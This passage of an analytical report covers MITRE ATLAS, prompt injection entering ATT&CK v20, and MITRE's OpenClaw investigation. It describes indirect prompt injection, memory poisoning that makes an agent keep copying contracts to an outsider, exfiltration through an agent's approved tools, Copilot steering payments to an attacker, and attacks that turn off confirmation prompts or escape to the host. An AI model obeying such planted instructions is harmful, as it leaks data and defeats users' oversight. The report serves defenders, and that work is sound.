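The second step is an indirect prompt injection, which was in ATLAS for almost three years before ATT&CK had an equivalent. From the third step on, the attack looks like an ordinary intrusion. ATT&CK has a technique for running commands, Command and Scripting Interpreter, with 13 sub-techniques, and offers advice on detection. A team using only ATLAS would have less help spotting the command, and one using only the 2024 version of ATT&CK would have had no entry for the prompt injection. The attack was a proof of concept, and Cursor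 asks the user for permission before running the command, so an attentive user could have stopped it.

### Keeping the catalogues in step

Colter and colleagues promised that ATLAS would follow each new version of ATT&CK. That December, Liaghati and Baker more cautiously described a plan that "may" keep the two in sync. ATT&CK has since moved from version 15.1 to version 20, and some of the changes were major. The security site Hermes Codex explains that version 19 split the old tactic for evading defences into Stealth, which covers hiding, and Defense Impairment, which covers disabling security tools. Version 19 also moved and renumbered techniques, so security teams had to update detection rules that used the old numbers. The ATLAS team has to check its references to ATT&CK for the same reason.

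The ATLAS and ATT&CK Enterprise tactics no longer match exactly. Version 20 of ATT&CK Enterprise has 15 tactics, and ATLAS shares 14 of them.

### Prompt injection enters ATT&CK

MITRE released ATT&CK v20 on 13 October 2026, with what its release notes call "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection as new techniques under the tactic Execution, in which an attacker gets malicious code or commands to run. The release also covers the theft of data through AI agents, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a report from a Japanese security site.

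Until then the two catalogues were divided fairly simply, with ATLAS covering attacks on AI systems and ATT&CK covering attacks on ordinary computers, including those in which the attacker used AI as a tool. Anthropic, for example, used ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious use of its model Claude, and found AI assistance in all 14 of the framework's tactics at the time. MITRE likewise added the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems to ATT&CK in v20.

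Prompt injection doesn't fit it, because the AI system is the target. The boundary had already started to become less clear in 2025, when Sundar wanted ATLAS to cover the malicious use of AI in cyberattacks as well as threats to AI systems.

There is a good case for listing prompt injection in both ATT&CK and ATLAS. Far more security teams work with ATT&CK than with ATLAS, and many of them now look after AI agents that can run commands and open files. Listing prompt injection in ATT&CK lets these teams plan for it without learning a second catalogue. The Cursor case shows that an attack on an agent with access to a company's computers is also an attack on those computers.

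The drawback is that one attack now has two sets of labels, which don't quite correspond. ATT&CK has two separate techniques for prompt injection, while ATLAS has a single technique with several variants. MITRE's description of the ATLAS technique covers direct and indirect forms, as well as a triggered form in which a user's action or a system event sets off the malicious prompt. If one company labels an incident with the ATLAS technique and another labels a similar incident with an ATT&CK technique, an analyst who searches for only one label will miss the other incident. The references between the catalogues can solve this if MITRE adds them for the new techniques and keeps them up to date.

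ATLAS still covers much that ATT&CK does not. CyberDefenders argues that a threat model built around computers and networks is of no use for the two tactics found only in ATLAS, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. An attacker who builds a backdoor into training data, for example, may never break into the victim's network. ATLAS can also describe a method before any criminal is known to have used it, because its case studies include exercises. ATT&CK may now be enough for much of the daily detection work at a company that only runs AI agents bought from others, but a company that trains its own models still needs ATLAS.

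## What the second phase added on AI agents, rapid reports and testing

In May 2025, Sundar set four aims for the second phase of Secure AI. Most of the results Cunningham and Dotter presented a year later concerned the ATLAS catalogue.

| Aim in May 2025 | Results reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expand ATLAS | At least 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies |
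| Speed up incident sharing | A first rapid investigation of public incidents, but nothing about the confidential portal |
| Produce verifiable reports of AI vulnerabilities | None |
| Develop red teaming and adversary emulation | Guidance, playbook structures and initial code for attacks on chatbots |

ATLAS also moved to monthly releases. At the end of 2024, Liaghati and Baker were still asking for contributions to a twice-yearly major update. A new knowledge graph lets users query the catalogue interactively and is the source for the ATLAS Agent, an AI assistant that answers questions about the catalogue. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter described the assistant as planned, and by August MITRE had a public GitHub repository for it.

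### Techniques against AI agents

An attacker who can influence what an AI agent reads may be able to influence what it does. In September 2025 MITRE ATLAS added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all of them about agents. It developed the agent entries with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

Several of the new techniques let an attacker gather information. In Discover AI Agent Configuration, the attacker finds out which data an agent can read, which tools it has and what triggers it, such as an incoming email. In RAG Credential Harvesting, the attacker uses the agent to search a company's internal documents for passwords.

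Other techniques let an attack last. AI Agent Context Poisoning manipulates the material that the agent's language model draws on. ATLAS distinguishes poisoning a thread, which affects the rest of one conversation, from poisoning the memory, which affects future conversations too. Suppose an agent reads a web page with an instruction to copy every new contract to an outside address, and stores this as the user's preference. The agent will keep copying contracts after the user closes the page. An attacker can get a similar result with Modify AI Agent Configuration, which changes the agent's settings file and affects every agent that shares it.

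In Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the attacker's prompt makes the agent leak confidential information through a tool that can send or write data. As Zenity explains, the agent might send an email, edit a document or update a customer record. This is difficult to spot because the agent is using an approved tool as its owner intended, and no malicious program has to run on the company's computers.

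ATLAS also renamed an older technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, to AI Agent Tool Invocation. The new name fits these attacks better because the tool itself may have no flaw.

The first update of 2026 added AI Agent Clickbait and AI Service API to the list. AI Agent Clickbait covers web pages designed to lure an AI browser into clicking a link or running code. AI Service API covers attackers who use a legitimate AI service as part of their infrastructure. That entry is based on SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API so that its traffic looked like ordinary use of AI.

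### Three levels of evidence

The project later added a filter for the maturity labels of September 2025 to the ATLAS website. The labels have three levels:

- *Feasible* means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Researchers who fool an image classifier they trained for the experiment have shown this much.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system. AI Agent Context Poisoning had this label in February 2026.
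- *Realized* means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. Exfiltration through an agent's tools had reached this level by the same date.

The labels address a common complaint that catalogues of AI attacks mix laboratory demonstrations with real crimes. A security team with little time can now filter out attacks that have never worked outside research.

The maturity levels are less useful for judging how likely an attack is. In its investigation of the AI agent OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) used maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood", which goes further than the definitions allow. A single incident is enough for the top level, so a technique that one attacker used once gets the same label as a technique that criminals use every day. Estimating likelihood would require incident counts, which MITRE has not published.

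### How much of the growth belongs to Secure AI

ATLAS grew quickly during the second phase. The September 2025 figures come from the ATLAS release notes. The November 2025 figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which takes them from MITRE's change log. The 2026 figures combine counts by CyberDefenders and EC-Council.

| ATLAS release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
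|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| Mid-2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

The September figures already include that month's 15 additions. Before those additions, ATLAS had 97 techniques and sub-techniques, and it had gained about 73 more by mid-2026. Secure AI reports that it helped with at least 45 of them.

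Cunningham and Dotter don't list Zenity among the participants they thank or mention it elsewhere. Zenity says it worked with ATLAS on 14 of the September entries, and its account of the first 2026 update lists five more techniques and the SesameOp case study. That makes 19 techniques and sub-techniques, which leaves about 54 from everyone else. Secure AI's total could therefore exclude all of Zenity's entries, but it could just as well include all 19. The Center has not published a list of the entries it counts.

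The collaboration with Zenity also predates the second phase. In March 2025, before Sundar announced the 2025 aims, ATLAS added eight techniques, four sub-techniques and a case study from Zenity's catalogue of attacks on generative AI, according to Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*. The case study shows how an outsider could manipulate Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant. When a user asks for a supplier's bank details, Copilot replies with the attacker's account number and cites a genuine-looking file, and the user then pays the attacker.

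Cunningham and Dotter carefully wrote that the project "helped develop, update, and expand" the matrix, which would be true even if a member had only reviewed an entry that Zenity drafted. Reviewing is a contribution, and the members' fees may have paid for some of the MITRE staff time that turned outside research into catalogue entries. But Secure AI deserves credit for only part of the expansion. The core agent techniques came largely from Zenity, a vendor outside the group that has the same commercial interest in them as the vendors inside it.

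The project counts at least ten new mitigations, but ATLAS had only nine more in August 2026 than in September 2025. ATLAS may have merged two entries, or the project may have started counting earlier.

### The OpenClaw investigation

The investigation of OpenClaw is the clearest example of work that the Center links to Secure AI. OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own devices. Users talk to it through messaging services such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it can carry out tasks on their computers without constant supervision. Users can add abilities by downloading "skills", extensions that other people have written.

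MITRE published its report on 9 February 2026, just over two weeks after the earliest of the four cases it examined:

- On 25 January, a researcher had found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. Through them the researcher could read the credentials for connected services and give the agent orders.
- On 26 January, researchers had shown that a skill on a public registry could carry a hidden malicious prompt. They also exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. Given how they got there, that number may not represent 4,000 real users.
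- On 1 February, a researcher had found that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer.
- On 3 February, researchers at HiddenLayer, a participant in the first phase of Secure AI, had shown that a web page could plant lasting instructions in OpenClaw. The attacker could then send it new orders from a distance.

These "critical incidents", as MITRE calls them, were discoveries and demonstrations by security researchers, and the report describes no victims. Starting with such cases is reasonable for a new product, since waiting for victims would defeat the purpose of a rapid report, but it means the investigation can't show what criminals were doing with OpenClaw.

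#### From four cases to a shared map

The ATLAS team wrote up all four as case studies. The case of the open control panels has ten steps and ten techniques, according to PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*. It starts with the search for open panels and ends with stealing private conversations and sending messages in the user's name, which the researcher could have done with the stolen credentials but did not. HiddenLayer's case is longer, with 18 steps and 17 techniques in PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*.

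MITRE then combined the cases into a single graph of attack paths. Three kinds of technique recurred: direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". A defender who blocks a step shared by many attacks stops all of those attacks.

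This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it rests on only four cases. Researchers chose what to study, and they may have tried prompt injection often because it is well known. Even a common step may not be necessary for an attack. The one-click attack, as MITRE summarises it, began with a link and a change to the agent's settings, with no malicious prompt, so a company that had blocked prompt injection completely would still have been vulnerable to it.

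The report also mentions seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" without identifying them. Its table of techniques includes two that Zenity counts among its own contributions, AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation. MITRE says attackers or researchers had already used all the listed techniques elsewhere, so they can't literally be unique to OpenClaw. The techniques describe agents in general, so they are more useful to companies that have never installed OpenClaw.

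#### The advice and its gaps

MITRE matched the weaknesses it found in OpenClaw to techniques and mitigations. The main ones are:

| Weakness in OpenClaw | ATLAS technique | MITRE's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows instructions it finds in web pages, messages and skills | LLM Prompt Injection | Add guardrails; restrict the use of tools when the agent is handling untrusted data |
| It stores web text, user commands and skill output in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Protect the memory, separate the agent's components, limit permissions and keep logs |
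| One agent can reach files, credentials and the network without approval | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Limit the permissions of the agent and its tools |
| It can delete data without asking | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Require human approval, limit the tools and add guardrails |
| Malicious input can switch off its security features | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Still under investigation |
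| Commands can break out of the isolated environment in which the agent runs | Escape to Host | Still under investigation |

Much of this advice is ordinary security practice applied to a new kind of software. A company would not give a new employee every password and permission to delete anything, and an agent deserves even less trust because text on a web page can change what it does. Limits on permissions also still work when the model has been manipulated.

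The most serious gap is in the configuration row. MITRE had no mitigation for changes to the agent's configuration, one of the three recurring techniques. The gap also weakens the other advice. In the one-click case, an attacker could change the settings so that OpenClaw no longer asked the user for confirmation. Human approval is therefore a safeguard only if neither the agent nor anyone who takes control of it can turn it off.

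MITRE described the investigation as the first in a series on agents. OpenClaw's documentation organizes the product's threat model by ATLAS tactics, so its developers can compare their list of threats directly with MITRE's.

### The plan for a vulnerability platform

The 2026 results show no trace of the most technical aim. Sundar wanted to combine existing tools for scanning and attacking AI models in a common platform, whose users would produce vulnerability reports that other people could verify and reproduce. Reproducibility matters more for AI models than for ordinary software because a model may answer the same prompt differently on each attempt, so a single screenshot of a bad answer is weak evidence.

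Two existing projects, the AI Risk Database and Dioptra, were supposed to supply the parts. MITRE describes the AI Risk Database as a tool for discovering vulnerabilities in public AI models. Liaghati and Baker took their inspiration for it from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can have a suspicious file checked by many antivirus programs. Dioptra is a software platform from the US standards agency NIST for testing how trustworthy an AI system is. NIST had released version 1.0.0 in July 2024.

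That December, Liaghati and Baker presented a plan in which a tester would run a model through Dioptra and send the results to the AI Risk Database. Anyone using the database could then repeat the test. Liaghati and Baker called Dioptra the "centerpiece". They were also looking for organisations to try a new system for submitting vulnerabilities.

MITRE does not appear to have announced that the AI Risk Database and Dioptra were connected, or that it had abandoned the plan. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's 2026 roadmap no longer lists vulnerability discovery as a separate aim. It includes "vulnerability analysis" in a longer list of tools, but doesn't mention the AI Risk Database or Dioptra there. The Center most likely folded a reduced version of the idea into its later work on tools. Dioptra is NIST's own software and doesn't depend on whether the plan went ahead.

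### Replaying attacks on company chatbots

Adversary emulation, in which defenders replay known attacks on their own systems, made more progress. In *Threat-Informed Defense is a Mindset, Not a Technique*, Sundar (2025) wanted these tests to follow structured playbooks and produce data for later forensic work. A company can learn from an ATLAS entry that chatbots are open to prompt injection, but it has to run a test to find out whether its own chatbot is.

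The project wrote guidance, best practices and a structure for playbooks. Its first scenarios concern prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The supporting code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up computer systems automatically from written instructions, and lets the tester choose the language model. A prompt that works on one model may fail on another, so a test is most informative when it uses the model the organisation has deployed.

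The Center plans to connect this work to Caldera, MITRE's free program for automated attack emulation. According to ADMIN Magazine, a tester using Caldera combines single attack steps into a sequence, which small programs carry out on the target computers. The tester can run the same sequence again after every change to the defences. An attack on a chatbot consists largely of text sent to a model, and the project intends to write new Caldera plugins for such attacks.

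In May 2026 the code was still "planned for public release" through the ATLAS pages on GitHub. MITRE does not appear to have announced the code's release since then. Until MITRE releases it, companies outside the project can't check how realistic the scenarios are or how many attacks they cover.

MITRE had already released two Caldera plugins for attacks on AI, Arsenal and Almanac, in early 2023. According to Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/arsenal*, Arsenal's code last changed in August 2023, which was before ATLAS had an entry for prompt injection. Vendors' guides still recommend it. Test code soon stops being useful if nobody adapts it to new models, while a catalogue entry can stay accurate for years. The new plugins will therefore need maintenance long after their release.

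### The aims for 2026

Secure AI 2026 has three aims, which no longer include faster incident sharing. The Center wants to keep expanding ATLAS and to add detection methods, including the data a company needs to collect to notice an attack. ATLAS has so far concentrated on how attacks work and how to prevent them. ATT&CK is much further along in detection, and its October 2026 version has 703 detection strategies for company systems, according to MITRE ATT&CK. Attacks through an agent's approved tools will be among the hardest to detect, because the defender has to tell a malicious email from the many legitimate ones the same agent sends.

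The second aim is a set of operational tools for testing, detecting, mitigating and responding to the attacks in ATLAS. The Center plans tools for emulation, vulnerability analysis, generating inputs that mislead a model, and threat hunting, which means searching a system for attackers who have already got in. Security teams would be able to try the tools in simulated environments.

Members' experience could show which of these tools companies need most. Fujitsu, Ensign InfoSecurity and Fortinet were due to discuss their use of ATLAS in a July 2026 webinar hosted by AttackIQ, another member. The announcement, Infosec Conferences' *Advancing MITRE ATLAS Through Collaborative R&D*, says the webinar would include examples of how ATLAS improved security programmes, but it doesn't describe any. No recording or summary seems to be public.

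The remaining aim is to identify how attackers use AI in cyberattacks, for instance to work faster. Sundar had included this in the research for 2025, but Cunningham and Dotter reported no results on it. ATT&CK has meanwhile added AI-enabled techniques, so the project will have to decide which of its findings belong in ATLAS and which in ATT&CK.
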